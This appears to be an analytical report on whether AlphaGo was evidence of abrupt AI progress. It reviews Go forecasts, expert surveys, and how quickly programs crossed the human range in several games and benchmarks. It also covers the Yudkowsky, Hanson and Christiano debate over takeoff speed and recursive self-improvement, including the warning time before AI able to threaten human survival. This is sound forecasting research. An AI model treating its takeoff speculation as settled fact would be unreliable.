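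Years later, Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters had given AlphaGo about a 20% chance against Lee. A critic called the claim false, citing the forecasts of 65% and 64% on the two platforms. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant superforecasters specifically, and that neither platform limited its questions to them.

The records partly support both sides. At least two superforecasters gave AlphaGo a 10% chance or less of winning, and Yudkowsky's 2017 comment shows that he didn't invent the memory for the later argument. But neither side produced an average for superforecasters alone, and two forecasts aren't enough to establish one. The second superforecaster also remarked that the other forecasts were going in the opposite direction. Yudkowsky was wrong about the match, as he had always said, and so were some excellent forecasters, while the wider public crowd was moderately right.

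AlphaGo won the match. The crowd had given it a 65% chance of winning, 13 times the first superforecaster's 5%. This is good evidence that the crowd judged this match better, but one match isn't enough to tell who is better at forecasting AI.

Another of Yudkowsky's predictions did better. While the first game was still in doubt, he tweeted that he would be most surprised if either player won only three games rather than four or five. He explained in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) that DeepMind had picked the date in advance, so AlphaGo was unlikely to have improved just enough for an even match. He added that AlphaGo's loss in the fourth game had surprised him.

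### Why the forecasts failed

Coulom expected a program to beat a professional in about 2024, and AlphaGo did so in October 2015, about eight and a half years earlier. This error is much larger than AlphaGo's lead over the trend, because Coulom was also more pessimistic than the trend. If the four-stone handicap of 2014 was a fair measure of the gap, the trend would have produced a win around 2018, which makes AlphaGo only about two and a half years early. DeepMind's ratings put the earlier programs further behind Fan and give a date between 2019 and 2021, which makes AlphaGo up to five and a half years early.

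Christiano made this criticism in a 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, arguing that people should not change their views of AI progress much because DeepMind could find one expert with a very bad forecast. Yudkowsky suspected that people had chosen to measure progress in stones because it made the past look smooth in hindsight. Christiano replied that his graph of Go progress dated from 2014, and that by a stone he meant a fixed difference in Elo rating.

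Christiano first estimated that the stronger program DeepMind published in 2017 was about five years ahead of schedule, but raised the figure to about ten after redoing the calculation in Elo points. The program was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, which put the program 11 years ahead of schedule before he allowed for hardware and for self-play, which had probably inflated the ratings. Nobody could have made this calculation in 2016, but it suggests that the people AlphaGo surprised were right to think something unusual was happening.

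Investment probably explains much of the forecasters' error. Christiano thought rapid progress had been possible in Go because so few people had worked on it. Some people had pointed to the role of investment in advance. Another reader of the blog that reprinted the Wired article expected ten more years of work to be enough, but said the date was hard to predict because Go research had such a small budget. According to Alex Champandard, whom Brundage cites, specialists at a meeting about a year before the Lee match generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or someone else could speed up progress.

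Coulom may have meant ten years at the usual level of effort. If so, AlphaGo didn't refute his forecast, because the level of effort changed. Forecasters could have avoided this ambiguity by giving two dates, one for small teams continuing as before and one for a large company joining in. Brundage similarly recommended regular forecasts for different levels of effort, data and hardware. Forecasters would still have had to estimate how likely a company was to join.

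A failed forecast is therefore weak evidence of a discontinuity, but it does show a lack of warning. Anyone who relied on Coulom's forecast to know when to prepare would have been unprepared in October 2015, whether it failed because of a jump in progress, his pessimism or Google's money.

### Surveys about AI in general

Experts surveyed about AI as a whole faced harder questions than the Go forecasters. *Superintelligence* reports a survey that Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people, made up of participants at two conferences, members of a Greek AI association and the hundred most-cited AI researchers, and 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

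The survey also asked how soon machines would then greatly surpass every human in most jobs. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. Among the most-cited researchers, the medians were 5% and 50%. Most respondents thus doubted that the step would take minutes or days, as in Bostrom's fast case. Their answers don't separate his moderate case from his slow one very well, because steps of five and twenty-five years both fall between the two cut-offs.

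These answers deserve less weight than the Go forecasts. Coulom knew how fast his field was progressing and had a clearly defined target, yet his forecast was off by more than eight years. The survey's respondents had neither advantage, and nobody had ever observed the transition they were asked about. Their doubts are a reason not to treat the premise of an abrupt transition as the expert consensus at the time, but they are weak evidence that the premise was false.

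A further problem is that researchers' stated rates of progress implied later dates than the ones they gave directly, as Grace observed in January 2015. Suppose a researcher thinks her field has covered a tenth of the distance to human-level AI in twenty years. At a constant rate, the rest would take 180 years, yet she might answer 2050 when asked for a date.

A researcher's two answers would be consistent if she expected abnormally fast progress, which is the only explanation Grace mentioned. Her answers would then show some support for the premise of abrupt progress. But she may instead have no reliable idea of how large a tenth of the distance is, since there is no agreed scale. She may also expect more money and people to enter the field, or may have repeated a date she heard from colleagues. To find out which, someone would have to survey the same people on both questions, show them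 the mismatch, and ask which answer they would change.

Coulom's direct estimate for Go was later than the date implied by the rate of progress, and the implied date was closer to the truth. For AI as a whole, the implied dates were later than the direct estimates. The Go result gives some reason to prefer measured rates to direct guesses, but only where people have measured the rate, and in 2015 nobody had done so for general AI.

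## How quickly programs passed through the human range

People often judge an AI program by comparing it with human players or workers. The human range on a task runs from a beginner's performance to that of the best human. A program that moves through this range quickly can seem to have improved suddenly, even if its rate of improvement has been the same for decades.

A program may pass quickly through the human range only because people's abilities on the task are close together. Suppose a program's rating rises by 50 points a year, starting from a human beginner's rating of 1,000. It will match the best human in two years if that person is rated 1,100, but in forty years if that person is rated 3,000. Progress is steady in both cases, with no discontinuity. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, also treats speed and continuity as separate questions.

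### The claim that the range is narrow

Yudkowsky had argued before AlphaGo that the human range is narrow. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, a page from January 2015, describes his argument. Yudkowsky put the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on the scale of intelligence, not at opposite ends, where people tend to picture them, because human brains differ little from one another compared with how much they differ from other animals' brains. Getting an AI from the idiot's level to Einstein's might then take much less work than getting it to the idiot's level.

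Writing about Go in March 2016, Yudkowsky said that an AI is either overwhelmingly stupider or overwhelmingly smarter than a person. He added that the time when AIs were roughly as good as the best Go players "was a week in late January".

He gave no measurement from that week, but the length of the period can be estimated roughly from ratings. AlphaGo's rating was 3,140 in October and very roughly 3,740 in March, assuming Lee's was 3,500. If it rose steadily, it gained about 120 points a month, or 28 a week. If "roughly as good" means within 100 points of Lee, a gap at which the weaker side still expects to score 36%, AlphaGo was roughly as good as Lee for about seven weeks. At the older trend of one stone a year, or roughly 200 points, the period would have lasted a year.

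Brundage took a similar view the day before the match. More hardware alone had raised AlphaGo from about 2,200 Elo points to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional strength, which suggested to him that humans might occupy "a fairly small band" of possible skill. DeepMind's own ratings give this only limited support. GnuGo, at 431 points, was about 3,070 points below Lee, and its grade of 5 kyu is already well above a beginner's 20 to 30 kyu. The gain from hardware therefore covered less than a third of the human range, and it required 280 times as many GPUs.

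### Crossing times on four tasks

| Task | Lower mark | Upper mark | Start | End | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating of 800, a beginner | Highest human rating, then 2,851 | 1957 | 2006 | 49 years |
| Go | 20–30 kyu, a beginner | Victory over the top-ranked player | By 1987 | 2017 | At least 30 years |
| ImageNet | 19% top-5 error, the median of five untrained people | 5.1% error, one practised annotator | 2012 | 2015 | 3 years |
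| Atari games | About half a games tester's score on the median game | The tester's score on the median game | 2013 | 2015 | About 2 years |

AI Impacts worked out the dates for chess, Go and ImageNet in October 2020, but researchers could see most of the contrast between them by the end of 2016. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) reported that chess programs took about four decades to go from beginner level to surpassing Kasparov, and backgammon programs about two.

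The dates for chess are approximate. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its starting point from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who apparently gave no source for it. The end date is the year Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902 on the Swedish rating list. The ratings on that list and the human ratings are based on different sets of games, so the comparison is inexact. Ending the period in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, would give 40 years.

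For Go, Grace measured the time programs took to pass through the human range up to AlphaGo's victory over Ke Jie in May 2017, after the period this report covers. Measuring to Lee Sedol's defeat in March 2016 instead gives at least 29 years. For other games, AI Impacts (2020) found that draughts programs took over thirty years to go from beginner to superhuman play, and that StarCraft programs took about twenty to reach a high professional level.

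Programs crossed the human range much faster on ImageNet, but the benchmarks for human performance are poor. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that five people who tried the task each labelled between 74% and 89% of the images correctly. AlexNet was the first contest entry to beat their median of 81%. Programs passed the lowest of the five scores in 2011 and the highest in 2014, so the crossing took four years if the lowest score is used as the beginner mark and one year if the highest is used.

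The upper end of the human range on ImageNet comes from one annotator, who practised on a few hundred images and then labelled 1,500. With so few images, chance alone could have moved the 5.1% error rate by about one percentage point either way. The 2015 winner's error rate of 3.57% falls below that range. But hardly anyone practises sorting photographs into a thousand categories, so nobody knows how well a talented person could do after years of training.

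Grace noted in January 2015 that the clearest cases of programs passing quickly through the human range were on easy or narrow tasks, such as arithmetic and narrow perceptual problems. ImageNet fits that description fairly well, but Atari games fit it less well because they require a program to choose actions as well as recognize images.

### DeepMind's Atari results

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described a program that learned to play old video games from the images on the screen and the score. Its neural network, called a deep Q-network (DQN), looked at the last four images and estimated the value of each possible joystick action. An action's value *Q* is the total reward the player can expect after taking it, with later rewards counting for less. The training rule was:

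*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + *γ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

Here *r* is the immediate reward for taking action *a* in situation *s*, *γ* is the discount on later rewards, and the last term is the estimated value of the best action in the next situation. Suppose an action earns 1 point, the network's estimate for the best next action is 10, and *γ* is 0.9. The right side is then 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. If the network's estimate for the first action was 8, training moves it towards 10.

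Successive screens are very similar, which can make training unstable, so DeepMind stored the most recent million frames of play and trained the network on random samples from them. It used the same network design and learning method for all seven games, but trained a separate network for each.

DeepMind compared DQN with a person who had played each game for about two hours. The last column below counts random play as 0% and the person's score as 100%:

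| Game | DQN | Human | DQN relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 168 | 31 | 560% |
| Pong | 20 | −3 | 232% |
| Enduro | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53% |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 3,690 | 11% |
| Q\*bert | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

DQN beat the human player on three games and did very badly on three others. Mnih and colleagues thought the hardest games required long-term strategies.

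In February 2015, DeepMind published DQN's results on 49 games. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported that DQN reached more than 75% of a professional tester's level in over half of them. It beat the testers on 47% of the games, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), but needed hundreds of hours of play.

Improved versions of DQN soon passed the tester on most games. In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), DQN beat the tester on 10 of the 22 games from Alien to Freeway, and the best new version did so on 17. On Asterix, the score rose from 50% of the tester's level to 4,520%. Brundage concluded in March 2016 that Atari programs had been roughly comparable to humans for only a very short period, around 2014 and 2015. By then the average across games was about 600%, though a few very high scores can raise an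 average a great deal.

DQN's performance against humans is weaker evidence for a narrow human range than it appears, because the usual human comparison is someone with two hours of practice, not the best human player. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) lists Breakout scores of 2 for random play, 30 for the usual human comparison and 864 for the world record. DQN scored 168, which is far above the usual comparison but only about a fifth of the way from random play to the record.

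In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) compared the tester's scores with world records on 58 games. The median record was 4,400% of the tester's level, and they called the tester's scores a beginner baseline. Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN, beat the record on only three games, even without a time limit. Record holders had played for several hours at a time, so some of the gap may reflect endurance rather than skill. Still, if the tester was close to a beginner, Atari programs entered the human range between 2013 and 2015 and remained inside it on most games in 2019.

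Passing through the human range also takes longer if a program has to beat the tester on every game instead of a typical one. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) dates that achievement to March 2020, when DeepMind published Agent57, more than six years after the first DQN results. That was still far earlier than AI researchers had expected in a 2016 survey, when they gave it a 50% chance of happening by late 2033.

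### How the starting point changes the answer

The same record in Go can support either side of the argument:

| Starting point | Start | Time until Lee's defeat in March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Human beginner | By 1987 | At least 29 years |
| Strong amateur, 5 dan | 2011 | About 5 years |
| First win against a professional on equal terms | October 2015 | 5 months |

*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) quotes an earlier claim by its author, Scott Alexander, that Go programs went from never having beaten a professional to overwhelming world champion in six months. His dates were right, but they leave out the years from 2011 to 2015, which also count if the human range includes amateurs. By 2011, the program Zen was already better than the vast majority of people who played Go as a hobby, and some of them trained against it. Programs then stayed near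 the level of the strongest amateurs for about four years.

Yudkowsky's remark about a week in January could still be roughly right, because it concerned only the best players. But it doesn't support his broader claim about the village idiot and Einstein, which requires programs to go quickly from ordinary to outstanding human performance. Go and chess programs took decades. Alexander had believed that the human range is narrow and thought the Go record supported this, but he found Grace's evidence against it "overall very convincing".

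One of Alexander's readers pointed out that people hold contests between humans and computers only where both have a chance of winning. Arithmetic programs passed everyone so quickly that nobody compiled decades of ratings for them. The available records therefore probably overstate how long programs typically take to pass through the human range.

A chess champion differs from a beginner in training as well as talent. A reader of Grace's 2015 post later objected that the wide range of human chess skill might come mostly from practice, in which case the human range of general intelligence could still be narrow. AI Impacts had partly anticipated this objection, suggesting that general intelligence might behave differently because training affects it less. The records are good evidence on the narrow-range claim for particular skills, but only indirect evidence for general intelligence.

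The similarity of human brains doesn't settle how quickly AI would pass through the human range either. AI Impacts argued that harmful mutations constantly appear in the human population, so people would vary in ability even if brains were very hard to improve. Breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't mean adding a random part would make it better. We can therefore infer little from the difference between two people about how much engineering work separates two AI systems.

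### Lee Sedol's win in game four

Yudkowsky wrote most of his comments after AlphaGo's second win. He suggested that AlphaGo might beat Lee even after giving him a one-stone handicap, and that professionals who judged the positions to be even were misreading the board. AlphaGo then played strangely in the fourth game and lost. Yudkowsky added a note that the loss at least partly invalidated what he had written.

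He denied that the loss meant AlphaGo was only slightly better than Lee. He thought the program was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its odd moves were too good for people to understand and a few were bad. He may be right, but the match result can be explained without bugs. Under the Elo formula, a player who is 240 points stronger, a lead of roughly one stone, loses about one game in five. A program without any unusual flaw could therefore have lost the same game.

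If AlphaGo did have serious bugs, it's hard to say when it left the human range, because its average play may have been better than any human's while its worst play was not. Yudkowsky used the name "Kasparov Window" for the stage at which a program is partly superhuman but a person can still learn its flaws and sometimes beat it, and he conceded that this window might be wider than he had thought. In chess, nine years passed between Kasparov's defeat and the date from which AI Impacts considers programs superhuman. In Go, the equivalent gap was 14 months, which is also much longer than a week.

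### Warning time

A short crossing can leave people with little warning even if progress is incremental. Suppose a safety problem takes ten years to solve, and researchers start work when programs reach beginner level. They would finish 39 years before programs pass the best human if the crossing took as long as it did in chess, but seven years after if it took as long as it did in ImageNet. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* applies this to AI in general, saying that the width of the human range determines how long people have between AI useful enough to affect the economy and AI capable enough to threaten human survival. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a later essay, warns that a steep but continuous rise could fit this transition into less than a year.

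Researchers can get more warning by tracking progress from well below human level. Image classification had existed for at least 14 years before programs matched an untrained person on ImageNet, so someone who had tracked error rates from the start would have had at least 17 years before programs passed the practised annotator. This works only if the scale extends below human level and researchers know roughly where human scores fall on it. The ImageNet organizers didn't publish the annotator's error rate until September 2014, about five months before programs beat it.

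## What jumps on single tasks could show about general AI

AlphaGo was four or five years ahead of the trend in Go programs, but safety researchers cared about Go mainly for what it might reveal about AI in general. The argument from AlphaGo to the abrupt premise has four steps:

1. Performance at Go jumped.
2. A new insight caused the jump.
3. General capability will behave like performance on tasks such as Go.
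4. Self-improvement will make the jumps larger.

Yudkowsky gave the fullest version of this argument in two Facebook posts that were public at the time, one on 27 January 2016 and one during the match against Lee in March.

### Yudkowsky's two posts

In the January post, Yudkowsky wrote that people sometimes asked him for signs that little time remained before very powerful AI. He thought AlphaGo was such a sign, unlike Deep Blue's victory at chess or robotic cars. A member of the discussion site Hubski copied the post into a thread about Fan Hui's defeat.

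Yudkowsky reasoned that the search methods that work in chess work badly in Go, and that human masters rely heavily on intuition, which they can learn because the brain's learning procedure works on many kinds of problem. If a neural network could learn Go in a similar way, and a single network design could learn many different Atari games, then AI researchers might be getting close to learning methods as general as the brain's. He was alarmed by the possibility that human intelligence is not very complicated and that existing algorithms already capture some of its foundations, though he did not claim that deep learning itself would lead to the most powerful AI.

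Yudkowsky inferred from AlphaGo that general intelligence has fairly simple foundations, and he expected further jumps for that reason, rather than merely extrapolating from Go to everything else. He named a similar jump in programs' ability to write software as a possible next sign. The programs would not have to reach human level, only do things that people had considered impossibly difficult for AI.

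He also thought AlphaGo refuted the view that progress always follows a smooth exponential trend unless AI is improving itself. He had already considered that view obviously false, but welcomed evidence that more people could interpret.

The March post describes how a jump in general AI might happen. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Yudkowsky joked that going from landing one person on Mars to overpopulation had taken only five months, the time between AlphaGo's matches against Fan and Lee. In his scenario, a company gets an exciting result from a more general algorithm, adds much more research effort and computing power, and gets a much more important result five months later. He expected more powerful AI technology to advance in bigger jumps, because bigger insights would drive it and developers could immediately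 apply each insight using all the existing hardware. He wrote, "We're not even in the recursive regime yet", meaning that these jumps were happening before AI had begun to improve itself.

The post also addressed Yudkowsky's old dispute with Hanson about whether gains would occur in one place. DeepMind had jumped ahead without working with any company that sold Go programs and, as far as he knew, had used very few of the refinements in the best open-source programs. In 2008 Yudkowsky had pointed out that AI companies did not trade modules with each other, and Hanson had answered that this would change as AI improved. Yudkowsky observed that by 2016 AI had improved and companies still did not trade modules.

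### Whether performance jumped

Yudkowsky was right that Go programs had jumped, but he exaggerated the size of the jump. In January he described AlphaGo as at least a decade ahead of the trend and attributed this to DeepMind. DeepMind was comparing AlphaGo with what experts had expected, so he was treating their surprise as a discontinuity. In its February newsletter, MIRI (2016) called the result "a major break from trend in Go progress", which is easier to defend. Brundage quotes Jon Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, who called it a "large, sudden jump in strength".

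It is less clear that progress jumped inside DeepMind. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page on a personal wiki, raises the questions of how many designs DeepMind tried before it found AlphaGo's and how good the second-best one was. DeepMind has not published such a history, but its tests of incomplete versions give some indication. On a single machine, the version without the value network was 487 Elo points above Crazy Stone and 474 below the complete program. If DeepMind's programs reached that level first, its internal progress came in two steps of about two stones each instead of one step of four. The public jump would be just as large, but each new idea would have contributed less.

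### How much of the jump came from insight

In March 2016, Yudkowsky explained AlphaGo as a case of "one company with a big insight". But by September 2021, when he discussed the speed of AI progress with Christiano, he thought AlphaGo had contained very little innovation compared with earlier AI technology. He was arguing against the assumption that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights has 95% of the final system's ability.

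If AlphaGo needed only a small innovation, it is not evidence that large insights cause large jumps. It could still be evidence that a small technical change can have a large effect, which is at least as worrying for someone who hopes for warning. But the innovation was not the only difference between AlphaGo and the other Go programs, which also lacked its hardware, training data and staff.

The effect of an insight can also depend on when someone has it. Brundage suggested that if DeepMind had done the same project ten or twenty years later, the hardware of that time might have taken the same algorithms from amateur to superhuman strength in one leap. Ten or twenty years earlier, the algorithms would probably not have produced a superhuman program. Yudkowsky's claim that hardware enlarges the effect of insights therefore seems right. It also implies that the largest jumps should come from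 ideas that people find long after computers are fast enough to use them. A field with many researchers has fewer such ideas left.

A reader of Hanson's blog pointed out that a program had recently beaten the best human players of Arimaa, a board game whose inventors designed it to be hard for computers. The program had gained about 400 Elo points in its last year. According to the reader, a couple of changes had added about 80 points each, a few had added 25 to 35, and many had added less. If "a couple" means two, the largest improvements supplied about 40% of the gain. The program passed the best humans without any single improvement as large as either of AlphaGo's networks.

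Recent research is mixed on whether algorithms improve in a few large steps. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, published in November 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made AI training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They tested many of the innovations from those years in small models and found that together these explained less than a factor of ten. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch from an older kind of language network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with computing power, so it was modest in small models and very large in big ones. This supports the claim that a single insight can matter enormously. But the benefit arrived gradually, as companies trained larger models, so a large insight may change the slope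 of progress instead of causing a jump. Both can also happen together. Epoch AI found in 2026 that reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved faster than other models.

### From one game to general capability

Hanson objected mainly to the step from Go to general capability. He discussed the March post with Yudkowsky on Facebook and then summarized his position in *How Different AGI Software*, a 2016 post on Overcoming Bias. He accepted that a small, secretive team can sometimes improve one product greatly with a single innovation. But he argued that nations grow much more steadily, because their output comes from many teams and no single innovation affects most of them. A firm can often keep its methods secret and do well, but a nation that stopped sharing innovations with others would hurt itself badly.

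Hanson defined AGI as software with nearly human competence across almost all the mental tasks that matter to an economy. That range is much closer to a nation's abilities than to a firm's, while a Go program's range is like that of an ordinary software product. So even if AlphaGo was a large jump by a small team, it was "not obviously a significant outlier" among software products. He asked people who disagreed to compile a dataset of software projects and show that some kind of AI program had unusually large and general gains. They could then estimate the probability that one small team would get far ahead of the world. He thought this scenario was possible but got too much attention for its importance.

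Hanson's reply is convincing that one game can show little about general AI, but his comparison of AGI with a nation assumes much of what is in dispute. A nation's economy is steady because it combines many separate activities. If general intelligence depends on a few shared mechanisms, an improvement to one of them could affect many abilities at once, and AGI would behave less like a nation than he expected.

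A month later, Hanson explained this part of his view to Holden Karnofsky and Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), he applied his earlier argument about modules to the brain, saying it appears to have so many that improving one would do little for the whole. He suggested using the past half-century of software as the benchmark for AI unless someone had a specific reason to expect AI to differ.

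Open Philanthropy thought a few insights were more likely to let an AI learn very quickly how to improve in many areas than to improve its performance in those areas directly. The finished system might be as complicated as Hanson expected, even if a few simple learning algorithms produced it.

For example, suppose a job passes through ten modules and each takes an hour. If engineers make one module ten times faster, the job still takes 9.1 hours. If one learning algorithm trains all ten modules and a better version makes each ten times faster, the job takes one hour. The number of modules is the same in both cases, so Hanson's evidence about the complexity of the brain does not settle the question, which depends on whether people have to improve the modules separately.

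AlphaGo is some evidence for the learning view, because training rather than hand-coding produced most of the detail in its networks. Brundage considered DeepMind's methods fairly general, since researchers had also applied deep reinforcement learning to robots and dialogue with little or no manual adjustment. But he thought this was still far from general AI, because each application produced a separate, narrow system. He described the progress so far as "general approaches for building narrow systems" and did not think it implied much progress towards general ones.

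A general system would need, among other things, transfer learning, the ability to use what it has learned on one task to perform another. Brundage thought transfer learning had not yet had its equivalent of the Atari or AlphaGo results. This gave safety researchers an idea of what to look for. If a new method produced a strong Go program and a strong translation program, each trained separately, that would show that the method was general. A single program that learned Go faster because it had learned translation would be much better evidence of general capability.

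### The argument after AlphaGo Zero

The dispute continued in October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which used one network, learned without any human games, and surpassed the best human players after three days of self-play. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, noted that it played better without using any of the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. He understood Hanson to think that accumulated knowledge of this kind would prevent rapid gains across many fields. He conceded that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", but he would not have expected a much less general system to advance as AlphaGo had if even general AI had to improve slowly, field by field, with components from many companies.

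Hanson answered that computer science had produced many simple general tools before. Computers sort lists far better than people, and linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, makes superhuman predictions in many fields. These tools had not brought AGI close. He considered AlphaGo Zero another such tool, and said he had never meant to imply that people had already found them all. In his experience, most real problems require complex combinations of simple tools, and managing that complexity is the main difficulty. He concluded that simple tools alone would not be enough for AGI, and that the team that found the last one would not get far ahead of everyone else.

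One reader objected that Hanson was treating AlphaGo Zero as almost no evidence. Neural networks had also recently replaced complicated hand-built systems in image recognition and Atari games, so the reader saw AlphaGo Zero as a third or fourth example of a pattern. The objection is fair, and the image and Atari results were already available in 2016. Another reader, who leaned towards Hanson, said he would change his mind if long-run data showed AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. That test follows from Hanson's reply, in which he wrote that the best evidence would be the actual complexity of strong, broad systems.

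Yudkowsky's one example of general ability that does not depend on games was the difference between humans and chimpanzees. In his 2021 discussion with Christiano, he argued that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but much less than 10% of humanity's impact on the world, so a small change in design can make an ability far more general. Hanson had attributed the difference largely to culture, which let humans accumulate knowledge, and saw the arrival of culture as a one-time gain. Christiano's explanation was that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will try to make every early AI as useful as they can.

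Christiano's explanation weakens the comparison between human evolution and AI, but leaves open how smoothly AI's usefulness would rise if engineers aimed for it. The human case remains the best evidence that general ability can rise quickly by evolutionary standards, but it is a single case, and it took far longer than any period a safety researcher would plan for.

### Jumps where little had been invested

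AlphaGo could also be a real jump that was never likely to recur in AI as a whole. When Christiano returned to AlphaGo in September 2021, he attributed the fast progress to the "extremely little investment" in Go before DeepMind arrived, according to the transcript by Christiano and colleagues. He had published the general argument for gradual progress in February 2018, and Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as Hanson's successor in the debate.

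When few people work on a problem, many affordable improvements remain untried. A company that arrives with a large budget can make several of them at once, and the public record jumps. When a problem is valuable and many groups work on it, somebody usually makes each improvement soon after it becomes possible, so no single group has many left to make. Christiano therefore expected jumps to become rarer as a technology gets more important and turns from what he called an innovation into an industry.

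He thought nuclear weapons were close to the most extreme jump one could plausibly expect, and that it was no coincidence that a country with about 35% of the world's munitions spending built them first. He thought the Wright brothers' aircraft was a more typical case. Few people had worked on such machines, and the first one had to improve a lot before it mattered. He thought deep learning was following the same course. AlexNet had been a surprising prototype, but by 2021 most new ideas helped about as much as a modest increase in model size.

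Yudkowsky replied that Christiano relied too much on investors being sensible. He noted that financial markets, which are much easier to enter than the chip industry, were reacting sharply to the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company, weeks after he had read about them. If well-funded traders can be late, AI companies might also miss a valuable improvement until one of them suddenly finds it. The example shows that investors can be late, but share prices can fall when beliefs change, while a jump in technology also requires an untried improvement to exist.

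A harder problem for Christiano's argument is deciding how broadly to define a field. Few people were working on heavier-than-air aircraft before the Wright brothers, but many were working on balloons and airships. After any jump, someone could point to a narrow specialty that had been neglected and claim that the argument still held. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2017 post described how this might happen with AGI. Companies might compete to build a shallow kind of intelligence that sells well at every stage, and neglect a deeper kind that has little commercial value until it is nearly complete. The deeper kind could then jump, even though many companies were working on AI as a whole.

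Researchers can avoid this problem by using the argument to make predictions in advance. Every industry has neglected specialties, so if these often produced sudden gains, the records of solar panels, rockets and computer chips should contain many jumps. AI Impacts found a low rate of large jumps in other technologies, which is evidence against frequent sudden gains, though weaker evidence about what happens in a field soon after the first large investments.

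Nobody had written out this argument by the end of 2016, but researchers already knew how small most Go projects had been. Someone who applied the argument in 2016 would have found it less reassuring than Christiano did in 2021, because companies had only recently begun to spend heavily on deep learning. Many tasks were probably still as neglected as Go had been, so more jumps on single tasks were likely.

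### What self-improvement could add

AlphaGo trained partly by playing against itself, which improved its moves and its judgement of positions. This was not recursive self-improvement, because people still designed the networks, the training procedure and the search, and a stronger AlphaGo was no better at designing its successor. Yudkowsky agreed that the gains had come without self-improvement. He thought this strengthened his case for fast progress, since self-improvement was the strongest reason to expect it and progress could be fast even before that began.

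This reasoning supports fast progress in the period before self-improvement. It does not show that self-improvement would make jumps larger, because researchers could not observe self-improvement in AlphaGo. Someone who doubted Good's argument before January 2016 had no new reason to accept it afterwards.

The 2021 debate shows that evidence from before AI self-improvement could settle little. Christiano argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is excellent at it. Yudkowsky answered with his comparison to a nuclear pile, in which a tiny step past the threshold changes the outcome completely. Christiano also expected acceleration. In one version of his forecast, AI's output doubles every year for several years, then doubles in six months and again in three once AI takes over the research. If each further doubling took half as long as the one before,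 an unlimited number would fit into one year. Real limits would stop this, but the rise would still be extremely fast.

Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that an AI able to transform itself in two years would come before one able to do so in two hours. Christiano thought the first would come years earlier, whereas Yudkowsky thought the interval might be much shorter. Smooth progress during the years when people did the research is compatible with both forecasts.

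### The argument from smooth records

The argument for incremental progress has the same structure as the argument from AlphaGo. Progress in chess, factoring and other areas has mostly been smooth, and the argument attributes this to many small improvements. It then extends the pattern to general capability and assumes that self-improvement will not change it. People who reject the argument from AlphaGo should apply the same tests to this one.

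The records look smoother overall than in detail. A yearly average for SAT solvers hid speedups of several thousand times on individual problems, and the chess ratings contained a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of progress. In 2021, Yudkowsky made the same criticism of gross domestic product (GDP), the total output of an economy. He said world GDP is one of the smoothest measures because it adds up a huge number of things, and a large improvement in one stage of production soon runs into limits at another. He expected AI to have little effect on GDP until it could bypass those limits entirely. In his example, someone with 95% of the technology to make a self-replicating organism does not get 10% of the organism's effect.

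This is a good reason not to treat a smooth total as proof that its parts are smooth. It also weakens Hanson's comparison with nations, whose growth is steady for the same reason. But the threshold in Yudkowsky's example is an assumption about AGI, and a sceptic can reasonably ask for evidence of it. Many useful abilities have no such threshold, for example translation, where a program slightly worse than the best one is still useful.

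Hanson had evidence that whatever makes progress smooth applies across fields. In the later conversation that AI Impacts recorded, he said that research progress is not lumpy in any academic field when measured by citations per paper. That would be surprising if a few insights produced most of the progress. But citations are a poor measure of performance, since hundreds of papers can cite both a minor improvement and the idea that made it possible. The transformer, for example, improved training efficiency far more than most other innovations did.

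Selection affects the evidence on both sides. People discuss AlphaGo because it was a jump, and they would have paid less attention to a Go program that gained one stone in 2015. Long smooth records come from tasks that people could score for decades, which excludes tasks on which programs failed completely until a new method arrived. Yudkowsky complained that people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry that has one. Christiano replied that he and others had looked at every example they could find and had hardly found anything like the jump Yudkowsky expected from AI. AI Impacts' collection supports Christiano here, because its researchers searched for jumps and still found that large ones were uncommon.

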